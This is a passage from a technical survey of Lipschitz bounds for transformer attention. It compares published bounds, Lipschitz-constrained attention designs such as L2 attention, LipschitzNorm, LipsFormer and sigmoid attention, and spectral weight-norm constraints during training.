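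The measurements come from the three pre-normalisation runs of the 774-million-parameter model mentioned earlier. Each run covered only 131 million tokens of web text, so the models were far from fully trained. At each checkpoint, Emadi sampled 512 attention rows from each of the first, middle and last layers, leaving out the first 16 positions, where a masked row has few tokens to attend to. The greedy splits he used give a guaranteed lower limit on $\theta$.

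Attention became much more concentrated over this period. The average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174, and the normalized entropy of the rows (1 for uniform, 0 for one-hot) fell from 0.987 to 0.726. Yet the median lower limit on $\theta$ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer at every checkpoint, so at least half the rows kept almost the maximum possible sensitivity in this norm.

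A minority of rows were exceptions. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the lower limit fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run, and the largest weights in these rows approached 0.9. These rows do little to tighten the layer's bound, because the bound uses the largest $\theta$ in each head.

For the same data, the worst-case bound is looser in the spectral norm. The largest weight in a row limits the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian, so the average norm over the sampled rows was at most 0.010 at the start and at most 0.174 at the end. The worst case is 0.5, which overestimates the average by a factor of at least 50 at the start and nearly 3 at the end. In the largest-token norm, the worst case is very close to the measured value for the median row.

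A high $\theta$ does not by itself make the output sensitive. With 100 identical tokens, $\theta$ is exactly 1, but moving attention weight between the tokens does not change the output.

### A case with a known answer

Identical tokens make a good test of the formulas because the true sensitivity is easy to derive. All scores in a row are equal, so every weight is $1/n$. The score path vanishes because every token equals the average, which leaves only the value path. Each output therefore moves by $W_V^T$ times the average movement of the tokens. The squared length of that average is at most $\|\Delta\|_F^2/n$, and all $n$ outputs move by the same amount, so the total change is at most $\|W_V\|_2\|\Delta\|_F$. The change reaches this bound when all the tokens move together in the direction that $W_V^T$ stretches most. The local constant is therefore exactly $\|W_V\|_2$ for any sequence length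 and any score matrix.

The table gives the formulas' values for the width-768 head at 100 identical tokens of length $R=\sqrt{768}$, with $\|A\|_2=1/8$ and $\|W_V\|_2=1$. For Hu and colleagues' bound, the query and key matrices also have norm 1.

| Formula | What it knows about the input | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact local constant | everything | 1 |
| Derived bound with $\sigma$ and actual column sums | variance of the tokens, total weight per token | 1 |
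| Castin and colleagues, version using distances between tokens | largest distance between tokens | 17 |
| Derived bound with actual column sums | longest token, total weight per token | 193 |
| Theorem 3 of Yudin and colleagues | $\|X\|_2$ and the attention weights | 193 |
| Derived bound over the whole set | longest token | 1,066 |
| Proposition 1 of Yudin and colleagues | longest token | 1,930 |
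| Castin and colleagues, main theorem | longest token | 3,330 |
| Hu and colleagues | $\|X\|_F$ | 1.55 billion |

It is reasonable for the bounds over the whole set to be large here, since they must also cover much worse inputs. But the formula in Theorem 3 applies only at this input and uses its actual attention weights, so its entire factor of 193 is looseness, which again comes from treating the softmax and the tokens separately.

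### Where the slack comes from

**Norms of separate matrices.** The bounds of Hu and colleagues and of Emadi contain $\|W_Q\|_2\|W_K\|_2$ instead of the norm of the product $W_QW_K^T$. How much this loosens the bound for a trained head depends only on the head's weights, so anyone who has them can compute it without running the model. The comparison on ViT-L cannot isolate this effect, because the bound of Hu and colleagues also differs from the others in its dependence on $n$ and in how it measures the input.

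The score path reaches its limit only for special arrangements of tokens and perturbations. The BERT measurements give the most direct evidence of how far ordinary inputs are from this worst case. Sensitivity grew like $\sqrt n$ for inputs arranged to favour one influential token, but not for ordinary text of similar token length.

Real tokens may also share a large common component, which adds to $R$ but not to the variance, since variance depends only on how far the tokens lie from one another. If the variance $\sigma^2$ of the width-768 tokens is at most $R^2/100$ in every direction, the $\sigma$ version of the derived bound falls from at most 1,066 to at most 107, even with $c=n=100$.

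Castin and colleagues use the same effect in the version of their theorem that depends on the largest distance $r$ between tokens. This version replaces $R\|A\|_2$ with a limit $\rho$ on the length of the vectors $A^Tx_i$. That limit controls how much a score changes when a key moves, but moving a query changes scores through $Ax_j$, which can be large even if every $A^Tx_i$ is zero. The theorem holds for every score matrix only if $\rho$ also limits the length of the vectors $Ax_j$. Omitting this condition makes no difference when the tokens are identical, because the contribution through the scores is then zero.

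$R$ is the length of the longest token, whether or not any other token attends to it. A single token twice as long as all the others makes the score path in the bound four times as large. The average lengths that Castin and colleagues report for BERT and GPT-2 can therefore understate the $R$ that a valid bound requires.

Many bounds use a uniform softmax factor, which replaces each row's sensitivity with the largest value any row can have. The average spectral sensitivity in Emadi's runs was well below that value, and the attention maps of ViT-L suggest that most rows are spread widely. But Theorem 3 uses the largest sensitivity over all rows, and Nair measured rows in GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B with sensitivities within 0.001 of the limit of 1/2. One such row in a head removes the advantage over the uniform factor for that head and input, even if the typical row is far less sensitive.

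**Adding over heads.** If the output matrix is orthogonal, the square of the layer's local constant is the largest eigenvalue of

$$J_1^TJ_1+\dots+J_H^TJ_H,$$

where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of head $h$. The layer's constant is therefore at least that of its most sensitive head and at most the square root of the sum of the squared constants. It reaches the upper end if all the heads respond most strongly to the same perturbation, and the lower end if each head responds only to perturbations that the others ignore. For twelve equally sensitive heads, the true value can therefore be as little as a twelfth of the plain sum.

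The ViT-L comparison works head by head, so the loss from combining heads does not affect it. The BERT and GPT-2 measurements cover whole layers, but Castin and colleagues prove their bounds for single heads and leave a finer analysis of multiple heads to future work. Running the power method once on each head and once on the whole layer would measure the loss directly.

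## Which changes to attention give it a Lipschitz constant over all inputs?

Dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs because tokens with larger norms make the scores more sensitive to input changes and spread the values further apart. Three changes prevent this: scoring by the distance between queries and keys, with equal query and key matrices; dividing the scores by the size of the whole input; and using cosine scores with normalised values. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid does not prevent it.

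### Scoring by distance

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product of query and key with a negative squared distance. In their L2 attention, token $i$ gives token $j$ the score

$$-\frac{\|W_Q^Tx_i-W_K^Tx_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

For a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, the numerator expands to $2q_i^Tk_j-\|q_i\|^2-\|k_j\|^2$. Since $\|q_i\|^2$ is the same across the whole row, it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on keys with large norms.

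If $W_Q=W_K$, every token is at distance zero from itself, so its score with itself is the highest possible, and distant tokens get very little weight. In the earlier sequence $(0,R,-R)$, with tokens of width 1 and all weights equal to 1, the first token's attention weights on the other two tokens are proportional to $e^{-R^2}$, which shrinks much faster than $R^2$ grows. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token peaks at 1.65, near $R=1.35$. With dot-product attention, it was 6,667 at $R=100$.

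If the query and key matrices differ, sensitivity can again grow without bound. Suppose tokens have width 1, the query is $2x_i$ and the key is $x_j$. With tokens at $R$ and $3R$, the first query is $2R$, which is equally far from both keys, so the weights are equal however large $R$ is. A small change in the first token then changes its output by $3R^2+0.5$ times as much. Kim and colleagues prove that sensitivity is unbounded whenever $W_K$ has full rank and differs from $W_Q$.

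The same failure affects cross-attention, where no key needs to lie near the query. With a query at 0 and keys and values at $R$ and $-R$, distance scores give a slope of $2R^2$. The guarantee for L2 attention therefore covers only self-attention. It still holds under a mask as long as each token can attend to itself.

Even with equal query and key matrices, attention may not be Lipschitz if the scores ignore part of each token. Tokens could be close together in the directions that the scores use and arbitrarily far apart in the others, so a small change in the attention weights could move the output a long way. Kim and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the values by $A=W_QW_Q^T/\sqrt{d_k}$ before applying $W_V$. The extra factor restricts the head, although they see little harm in it because $W_V$ transforms the result anyway. Each value becomes a linear function of the corresponding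 key, so a head with $d=768$ and $d_k=64$ can read only the 64 directions that its scores use, whereas an ordinary head can use one part of a token to choose what to attend to and copy another part.

### The bound for L2 attention

The proof limits how far away, on average, the tokens in a row can be. Let $y_j=W_Q^Tx_j/d_k^{1/4}$, so that the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $-\|y_i-y_j\|^2$, and write $z_j$ for the distance $\|y_i-y_j\|$. The average squared distance under the weights of row $i$ is

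$$\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}z_j^2e^{-z_j^2}}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-z_j^2}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from the token's score with itself. Call the maximum of this expression $\lambda_n$. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that at the maximum all the other tokens have the same squared distance, $1+\lambda_n$. Substituting this back gives

$$\lambda_n\,e^{\lambda_n+1}=n-1.$$

The solution grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$. Distant tokens can hold much of the weight only if there are many of them, and the number needed grows exponentially with their squared distance.

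The variance of the $y_j$ under the weights is at most this average squared distance, so it is also at most $\lambda_n$. In the Jacobian, the moving query contributes at most $2\lambda_n\|A\|_2$ to each output and the moving keys contribute the same, by Cauchy–Schwarz. The value path adds $\|A\|_2$. Combining the $n$ outputs introduces a factor of $\sqrt n$, and since $\|A\|_2=\|W_Q\|_2^2/\sqrt{d_k}$, the bound for one head in the Frobenius norm is

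$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d_k}}\,\big(4\lambda_n+1\big)\,\|W_Q\|_2^2\,\|W_V\|_2.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ and $d_k=64$, $\lambda_n$ is 4.42 and the factor before the weight norms is about 74. The token radius $R$ does not appear.

For several heads, the printed theorem sums $\|W_Q\|_2^2\|W_V\|_2^2$ over heads inside a square root, but the proof gives $\|W_Q\|_2^4\|W_V\|_2^2$ for each term. The two agree when the query matrices have norm 1. The printed bound is too small for very large query matrices, because if all tokens are identical and move together, the output's change can grow with the square of $\|W_Q\|_2$.

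Kim and colleagues also give a bound in the infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single entry. The factor is $4\lambda_n+1/\sqrt{d_k}$, or 17.8 in the same example, and it grows like $\log n$. This bound uses the largest absolute row sums of the weight matrices, which can be far larger than their spectral norms. The proof also yields a bound in the largest-token norm, because it treats each output separately before combining them. Omitting the combining step removes $\sqrt n$ and gives a factor of 2.3.

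At $n=100$, the Frobenius factor is 14, compared with the derived bound of 1,066 for the dot-product head with $R^2=768$ and unit weight norms. Part of this gap comes from the extra factor $A$, which shrinks the values at least eightfold. If $W_V$ grew eightfold to compensate, the L2 bound would be 115.

To test whether the bounds are tight, Kim and colleagues searched for the input with the largest Jacobian norm, using one head, tokens of width 1 and 50 random starting points for each sequence length. Between 100 and 1,000 tokens, the largest infinity norms they found rose at nearly the same rate as the upper bound but stayed below it. This supports the $\log n$ growth, though the bound's constant factor may be too large. In the Euclidean norm, the search was less reliable, and the largest values it found seemed to grow only like $\log n$. Either the search missed the worst inputs or the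 bound of order $\sqrt n\log n$ is loose.

### Invertible attention and its cost

Dividing L2 attention by slightly more than the bound on its Lipschitz constant gives a layer $f$ with a Lipschitz constant below 1. Kim and colleagues call this layer contractive L2 attention. The repeated substitution described earlier can then invert the block $x+f(x)$.

They also tested inversion without this division. They scaled the outputs of randomly initialised eight-head layers by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and used inputs with one token set to zero and the other 63 chosen at random. Repeated substitution recovered the inputs of L2 attention when the scale was small enough, but failed for dot-product attention.

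To measure the drop in modelling ability, they trained small transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The table gives the lowest test loss reached during training at a fixed learning rate.

| Layers | Dot product | L2, equal query and key matrices | Contractive L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
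| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

L2 attention did slightly worse than dot-product attention of the same depth with four to eight layers, but slightly better with ten (1.019 against 1.025). Contractive attention did clearly worse at every depth compared, and needed 16 layers to match the dot-product model with four. But both L2 versions trained with up to 18 layers, the most that fitted on one processor, while the dot-product model failed to train with more than ten.

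In separate runs with tuned learning-rate schedules, switching to distance scores while keeping separate query and key matrices barely changed performance. Making the matrices equal lowered performance slightly, and doubling their width to restore the number of parameters did not make up the difference. Computing distances adds little time. With five layers, one pass through the training data took 108 seconds with distance scores and equal matrices, and 110 seconds with dot products.

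### Dividing the scores by the size of the input

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, keep the dot product but divide every score by a number computed from the whole input. Let $u$ be the Frobenius norm of all the queries together, $v$ the length of the longest key and $w$ the length of the longest value. Their method, LipschitzNorm, uses the score

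$$\frac{q_i^Tk_j}{\max(uv,\;uw,\;vw)}.$$

Dividing by at least $uv$ keeps every score between $-1$ and $1$. When a query moves, its effect on the output through the scores is at most proportional to the longest key times the longest value, and dividing by at least $vw$ cancels that factor. Dividing by at least $uw$ does the same when keys move.

Scaling all the tokens by $t>0$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by $t^2$, so the attention weights stay the same and the output scales by $t$. The local Lipschitz constant is therefore the same at $X$ and $tX$. The divisor depends on the largest tokens, so a single short token does not make attention very sensitive, as it would if each token were normalised separately.

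For $n$ queries and $n$ keys, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the queries, keys and values jointly is at most

$$e^{\sqrt3}+2\sqrt6\approx10.6.$$

The constant does not depend on $n$ or $R$. For self-attention with query, key and value matrices of norm 1, the bound becomes $10.6\sqrt3$, or about 18.

With this change, attention can no longer concentrate on a few tokens in a long sequence. When scores lie between $-1$ and $1$, as in query-key normalisation with a scale of 1, no weight among 100 tokens can exceed about 7%. If all 100 queries have the same length, $u$ is ten times that length, the scores lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and no weight can exceed 1.2%. In a text-generating model, $u$, $v$ and $w$ would also let later tokens influence earlier outputs, because they depend on the whole sequence. To prevent this, the model would have to compute them separately for each prefix.

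These limits matter less in graph attention networks, where each node averages only over its neighbours. With four neighbours, one can still get 71% of the weight. Dasoulas and colleagues tested LipschitzNorm on such networks, using the version for scores that are linear in the input. When they trained a 20-layer network on Cora, a citation graph of scientific papers, the gradients of the attention weights grew to around $10^8$ without normalisation but stayed stable with LipschitzNorm.

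The accuracy gains are largest in deep networks:

| Network with 30 layers | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain graph attention | 29.5% | 28.2% |
| With residual connections | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| With LipschitzNorm | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| With both | 69.4% | 68.7% |

Depth did not help on the standard task, where all node features are available. The best Cora accuracy with LipschitzNorm was 83.1%, from a network of only five layers, against 82.3% for plain graph attention with two. Depth did help when Dasoulas and colleagues removed the features of all unlabelled nodes, so that information had to travel further. The best accuracy on PubMed was then 73.3% with 15 normalised layers, against 63.1% with four plain ones. Because the normalisation also bounds the scores and flattens the attention weights, these results do not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constant.

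### Cosine scores and normalised values

Query-key normalisation bounds the scores but not the values. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also normalises the values. It divides each query, key and value vector $u$ by $\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\epsilon}$, so none is longer than 1. The score is the dot product of query and key times a fixed or learned number $\tau$, and a second number $\nu$ multiplies the output.

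When a token moves, its normalised query changes by at most $\|W_Q\|_2/\sqrt\epsilon$ times as much, and its key and value behave in the same way. Every factor in the Jacobian therefore has a limit. The published bound in the Frobenius norm is

$$\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(n(n-1)\,\tau\,\|W_K\|_2+(n-1)\,\tau\,\|W_Q\|_2+n\,\|W_V\|_2\Big).$$

With $n=100$, $\tau=12$ as in their experiments, $\nu=1$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and unit weight norms, this is about 76 million. Most of that is looseness. Since the normalised keys and values lie in a ball of radius 1, the variance argument used earlier for dot-product attention gives

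$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(\sqrt n\,\tau\,\|W_K\|_2+\tau\,\|W_Q\|_2+\sqrt n\,\|W_V\|_2\Big),$$

which is about 45,000 and grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $n^2$.

Even the true constant is large. If one token is at zero and the others split between opposite keys with opposite values, moving the zero token can move its output about $\tau/\sqrt\epsilon$ times as far, which is roughly 3,800 times in this example. The dot-product head has a constant of at most 1,066 on tokens with $R^2=768$. So although cosine attention has a Lipschitz constant over all inputs, that constant can be larger than dot-product attention's constant on a bounded set.

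If $\epsilon=0$, there is no such constant, as with a normalisation layer. Newhouse and colleagues note that the official LipsFormer code sets $\epsilon=0$ when normalising queries and keys, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible, and that LipsFormer does not constrain its weight matrices during training. Qi and colleagues intend their guarantee for the start of training and say that limiting certain scaling parameters could extend it. The bound also contains the norms of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so these would need limits too.

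LipsFormer reached higher accuracy than the Swin vision transformers it builds on, in training on ImageNet photographs without the usual gradual increase in the learning rate:

| Size | Swin | LipsFormer-Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Small | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| Base | 83.5% | 84.0% |

The new attention layer may not account for these gains. LipsFormer also adds convolutions, and its tiny version has 31 million parameters compared with Swin's 29 million. In shorter runs with a related design, removing the convolutions lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 80.7%.

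In the same short runs, cosine attention reached 81.6% and L2 attention 81.3%, while dot-product attention diverged. But these networks replaced LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts each token's mean and multiplies by constants without fixing the token's length. Dot-product attention therefore lacked the bound on token length that LayerNorm normally provides, so its divergence here is weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

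### Sigmoid attention

Softmax makes the tokens in a row compete for a total weight of 1. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, give each pair of tokens an independent weight instead:

$$P_{ij}=\sigma(x_i^TAx_j+b),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad b=-\log n.$$

When the scores are near zero, the bias $b$ makes each weight about $1/n$, so the output starts out close to an average. The weights in a row need not sum to 1, and for high scores their sum can approach $n$.

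The sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, as Luo and colleagues confirm, half that of softmax. But the scores are still products of two tokens, so their slope still grows without limit. For the sequence $(0,R,-R)$ with $A=W_V=1$, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

$$\tfrac38R^2+\tfrac14,$$

which is 3,750 at $R=100$. Sigmoid attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

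Ramapuram and colleagues do not claim one. Their theorem bounds the local constant at a given input by

$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(\sigma_\infty+2\sigma'_\infty\,\|A\|_2\,\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma_\infty$ is $n$ times the largest attention weight and $\sigma'_\infty$ is $n$ times the largest slope of the sigmoid at any score. The bound contains the mean squared length of the tokens instead of the largest. If one of 100 equally long tokens becomes ten times longer, the mean only doubles, while $R^2$ grows a hundredfold.

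Ramapuram and colleagues contrast the $R^2$ in their sigmoid bound with the exponential growth that Castin and colleagues proved for softmax. That exponential growth appears only when the sequence can be arbitrarily long. At a fixed length, the bound for softmax attention also grows like $R^2$. The sigmoid bound also depends on length and scores through $\sigma_\infty$ and $\sigma'_\infty$, which at a fixed length can be as large as $n$ and $n/4$. To remove $n$, Ramapuram and colleagues assume that no score exceeds some $\mu$ in absolute value, which limits both to $e^\mu$. But $\mu$ can be as large as $R^2\|A\|_2$, so $e^\mu$ can grow exponentially with $R^2$.

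In the width-768 example with 100 tokens, sigmoid attention can in fact be more sensitive than softmax attention. Let $A=vv^T/8$ for a unit vector $v$, let $W_V$ preserve $v$, and put 99 tokens at $Rv$ and one at $1.33v$. The short token's scores with the others are about $\log100$, which cancels the bias and puts the sigmoid at its steepest point. A small movement of that token along $v$ changes all 99 weights in the same direction, and its output moves about

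$$99\times\tfrac14\times96=2{,}376$$

times as far. The softmax head cannot exceed 1,066 on the same set of inputs. In softmax attention, one token's gain in weight is another's loss, so moving weight among identical tokens changes nothing. Sigmoid weights can all rise together.

*Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a paper on models of gene activity in single cells, restates the theorem's bound as a constant times the mean squared token length, and says the constant depends on neither sequence length nor score size. The example above contradicts this, because the sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$ while the mean squared length hardly changes. The restated bound also falls to zero when all the tokens are zero, although the output is still sensitive to perturbations through the value path.

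Sigmoid attention can still be a good choice in practice. Ramapuram and colleagues report that it matches softmax in language, vision and speech tasks, and that their implementation computes attention about 17% faster at inference. They warn that the theorem doesn't describe typical sensitivity. Their sigmoid language models did worse than softmax at first because attention outputs were too large early in training. One remedy was a negative bias whose magnitude grows with $\log n$.

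### Partial solutions from 2026 and a comparison

QK-MAP, by Tao and colleagues, builds queries and keys from sines and cosines, but its values can still grow with the tokens. Its worst-case sensitivity can therefore grow like $R$, more slowly than the $R^2$ of dot-product attention. Building the values from sines and cosines too would give a Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but how much accuracy this would lose is unknown. The layer of Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb also lacks a constant over all inputs, because its constant with respect to the context depends on which inputs are allowed.

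The table compares the main designs, including how their Lipschitz constants grow with $n$ in the Frobenius norm at fixed weight norms. Every design has a finite constant whatever its weight norms are. Guaranteeing a specific numerical bound requires limiting those norms, except in contractive L2 attention, which divides by a bound that includes them.

| Design | Constant over all inputs? | Growth of the bound with $n$ | Restriction on the form of the weights | Reported effect on accuracy |
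|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attention | Yes | $\sqrt n\log n$ | Equal query and key matrices; values pass through $A$ | Slightly worse than dot product at 4 to 8 layers, trains at greater depth |
| Contractive L2 attention | Yes, below 1 | None, but the divisor grows | Same as L2 attention | Needs about 16 layers to match 4 |
| LipschitzNorm | Yes | None | None | Between 0.2 points lower and 1.5 higher on graphs with all features; large gains in deep networks |
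| LipsFormer's cosine attention | Yes, if $\epsilon>0$ | $n^2$ as published, $\sqrt n$ as derived here | None | 0.5 to 1.4 points above Swin, with other changes |
| Sigmoid attention | No | $n$ at fixed $R$ | None | Matches softmax when initial outputs are small |

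## What happens to the bound across a whole transformer?

A transformer stacks attention and feed-forward layers, and their bounds multiply. One width-768 head has a bound of 193 in the largest-token norm. Twelve attention layers with that bound, joined by residual connections, have a combined bound of about $3\times10^{27}$, not counting the feed-forward and normalisation layers.

### How layer bounds multiply

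A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so the step computes $x+f(x)$. The identity has constant 1, so a layer with constant $L$ gives a step with constant at most $1+L$. For $N$ steps in a row, the composition rule gives

$$(1+L_1)(1+L_2)\cdots(1+L_N).$$

With $L=193$ and $N=12$, this is $194^{12}\approx2.8\times10^{27}$.

The value 193 applies only to tokens with $R^2\le768$, and a residual sum can leave that set. Normalisation before attention keeps every attention input inside it, but adds a constant of its own. For a complete layer that normalises before both attention and the feed-forward step, Emadi proves the bound

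$$\big(1+L_{\mathrm{norm}}\,L_{\mathrm{att}}\big)\big(1+L_{\mathrm{norm}}\,L_{\mathrm{ff}}\big)$$

in the largest-token norm. With $L_{\mathrm{norm}}=316$, $L_{\mathrm{att}}=193$ and a feed-forward constant of 1, a single layer has a bound of 19 million and twelve layers have a bound of about $3\times10^{87}$. Most of the increase comes from tokens near zero, where normalisation is most sensitive. If every token keeps a root-mean-square size of at least 1 throughout the network, normalisation with unit gain amplifies nothing. Each layer then contributes at most $194\times2=388$, and the product is about $10^{31}$.

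As in feed-forward networks, the product is exact only if the layers' directions of greatest stretch line up. If every block $f$ is the identity, which has constant 1, each step doubles its input, and twelve steps multiply a perturbation by 4,096, which equals the product. If every block instead rotates a plane by 90 degrees, its constant is still 1, but its output is perpendicular to its input. Each step then stretches a vector by only $\sqrt2$, and twelve steps multiply a perturbation by 64.

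Emadi expands the Jacobian of the whole stack as

$$\prod_k(I+J_k)=I+\sum_kJ_k+(\text{products of two or more of the } J_k),$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of block $k$. If the blocks write only to coordinates that no block reads, all the products vanish. Twelve blocks with constant 193 then have a combined constant of at most $1+12\times193=2{,}317$. The constants of the individual layers cannot distinguish this network from one whose sensitivity is near $10^{27}$.

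### Residual connections that do not compound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with a Lipschitz bound that holds throughout training. To limit compounding, they replaced the plain residual sum with a weighted average from *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,f(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of residual connections. If $f$ has constant $L$, the average has constant at most $1+(L-1)/N$. For $L=1$ this equals 1, so the bound stays at 1 at any depth. For larger $L$, the product over all $N$ connections stays below $e^{L-1}$. With $L=2$ and 24 connections, the weighted version has a bound below 2.72, while plain residual sums give $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion.

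The averaging has less effect when $L$ is large. For twelve attention layers with $L=193$, it lowers the bound from $3\times10^{27}$ to $17^{12}$, about $6\times10^{14}$. The averaging also limits what each block can contribute, because each block's output enters with a weight of only 1/24. After 24 connections, the original token still has a coefficient of 0.36 in the sum.

### An attention block with constant 1

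This construction requires each block to have a Lipschitz constant of about 1. Newhouse and colleagues measure queries, keys and values in the rescaled largest-token norm, which divides each vector's Euclidean length by the square root of its number of entries. They also divide the dot products by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$. The usual scaling suits random vectors, whose dot products are typically about $\sqrt{d_k}$ in size. But a query and a key of rescaled size 1 have a dot product of $d_k$ when they point the same way, so dividing by $d_k$ keeps every score between $-1$ and $1$.

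Now let the queries, keys and values move by $\Delta q$, $\Delta k$ and $\Delta v$. With fixed attention weights, the outputs move by at most $\|\Delta v\|$, because averaging cannot lengthen the longest movement. Each score changes by at most $\|k\|\,\|\Delta q\|+\|q\|\,\|\Delta k\|$. The absolute weight changes in a row add up to at most the largest score change, since the factor $\theta$ in Emadi's identity never exceeds 1. Multiplying by the size of the longest value gives a total output movement of at most

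$$\|\Delta v\|+\|v\|\,\|k\|\,\|\Delta q\|+\|v\|\,\|q\|\,\|\Delta k\|.$$

If we measure the joint perturbation as the sum of the changes in the queries, keys and values, we get the bound stated earlier, $\max(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|))$. This bound is 1 when the queries, keys and values all have size at most 1.

In self-attention, changing one token changes its query, key and value. If all three weight matrices have norm 1, these changes can add up to three times the change in the token. Newhouse and colleagues multiply the output of attention by 1/3 to compensate.

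The earlier bound for a single head agrees with this result. In the rescaled norm, a matrix from 768 to 64 dimensions has norm 1 when its spectral norm is $\sqrt{64/768}\approx0.29$. If the query and key matrices have this spectral norm and the scores are divided by $d_k$, then $\|A\|_2=1/768$. This lowers the factor $1+2R^2\|A\|_2$ from 193 to 3, and multiplying by 1/3 gives 1. However, attention can then hardly concentrate, as with cosine scores at a scale of 1.

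A model can recover sharper attention by multiplying the scores by some $c>1$, but this also multiplies the effect of moving a query or key by $c$. The paper's formula contains $\sqrt c$ instead of $c$, which is enough only if the calculation also multiplies the norms of the query and key matrices by $\sqrt c$.

### Constraints as operations on singular values

The bound of 1 for the block requires weight matrices of norm 1, so the training procedure must control their norms. Any matrix factors as $W=U\Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ preserve lengths and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values. The product $WW^TW$ equals $U\Sigma^3V^T$, so a polynomial with only odd powers changes the singular values but not $U$ or $V$. A computer can apply it by matrix multiplication, without finding the factors.

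The choice of optimiser affects the bound because each update changes the weight norms. AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales each entry of an update separately and does not control the update's spectral norm. Muon, introduced in 2024, makes all the singular values of each update roughly equal, so the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate $\eta$ if the approximation never overshoots.

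This property turns weight decay into a strict limit. Weight decay with strength $\lambda$ multiplies every singular value by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, and the update then adds at most $\eta$. A norm of $w$ becomes at most

$$w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta,$$

which is smaller than $w$ whenever $w>1/\lambda$. A matrix that starts with a norm below $1/\lambda$ can never exceed it. With $\lambda=0.1$, for example, the limit is 10.

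Other methods act on the weights after the update. The table shows how several of them change a matrix with singular values 2.5, 2.2 and 0.2 when the target limit is 2. The 10% decay in one step is far stronger than in practice.

| Method | Operation on the singular values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Multiplies all by $1-\lambda\eta=0.9$ | 2.25, 1.98, 0.18 |
| Spectral normalisation | Scales all so that the largest becomes 2 | 2, 1.76, 0.16 |
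| Spectral hammer | Sets only the largest to 2 | 2, 2.2, 0.2 |
| Spectral hard cap | Lowers all those above 2 to 2 | 2, 2, 0.2 |
| Spectral soft cap, $\alpha=0.05$ | Applies $\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$, then $\sigma+\alpha\sigma^3$ | 1.97, 1.90, 0.20 |

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit but also weakens directions that were already within it. The hammer changes only one direction per step, so it gives no guarantee when an update raises several singular values at once. The soft cap, which Newhouse and colleagues designed for Muon, reduces large singular values much more than small ones. Its two cubic terms almost cancel, leaving a reduction of about $3\alpha^2\sigma^5$. In the table, it lowers the largest singular value by 0.53 and the smallest by about two millionths.

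The strength $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate. Newhouse and colleagues compute the smallest $\alpha$ that brings a singular value at the limit back to the limit after one update. They prove that the norm never exceeds the limit with this $\alpha$. For a limit of 2, an update of norm 0.05 and no weight decay, $\alpha$ is about 0.023. The hard cap relies on a fixed approximation, so its errors can accumulate as the learning rate goes to zero.

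To compare these methods, Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small feed-forward networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 800 transformers on Shakespeare. Muon consistently reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. Of the methods they combined with Muon on CIFAR-10, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of ordinary weight decay's accuracy.

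### Accuracy under an enforced bound

A small transformer can perform well under a tight bound. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published six-layer baseline. The baseline used AdamW and may not have been well tuned, so the constraint may not explain the difference.

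The published bound needs a small correction. Newhouse and colleagues divide the GeLU activation function by 1.1289, its largest slope, to give it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but their formula for the feed-forward constant then divides by 1.1289 again. Removing the extra division raises the bound by at most a factor of 1.1289 per layer, so the three-layer model's bound is below 2.9 but possibly above 2.

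Larger models on web text show a steeper trade-off. The table lists results for twelve-layer transformers with 145 million parameters. The constrained models don't use normalisation layers, query-key normalisation or a cap on the output scores.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
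| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
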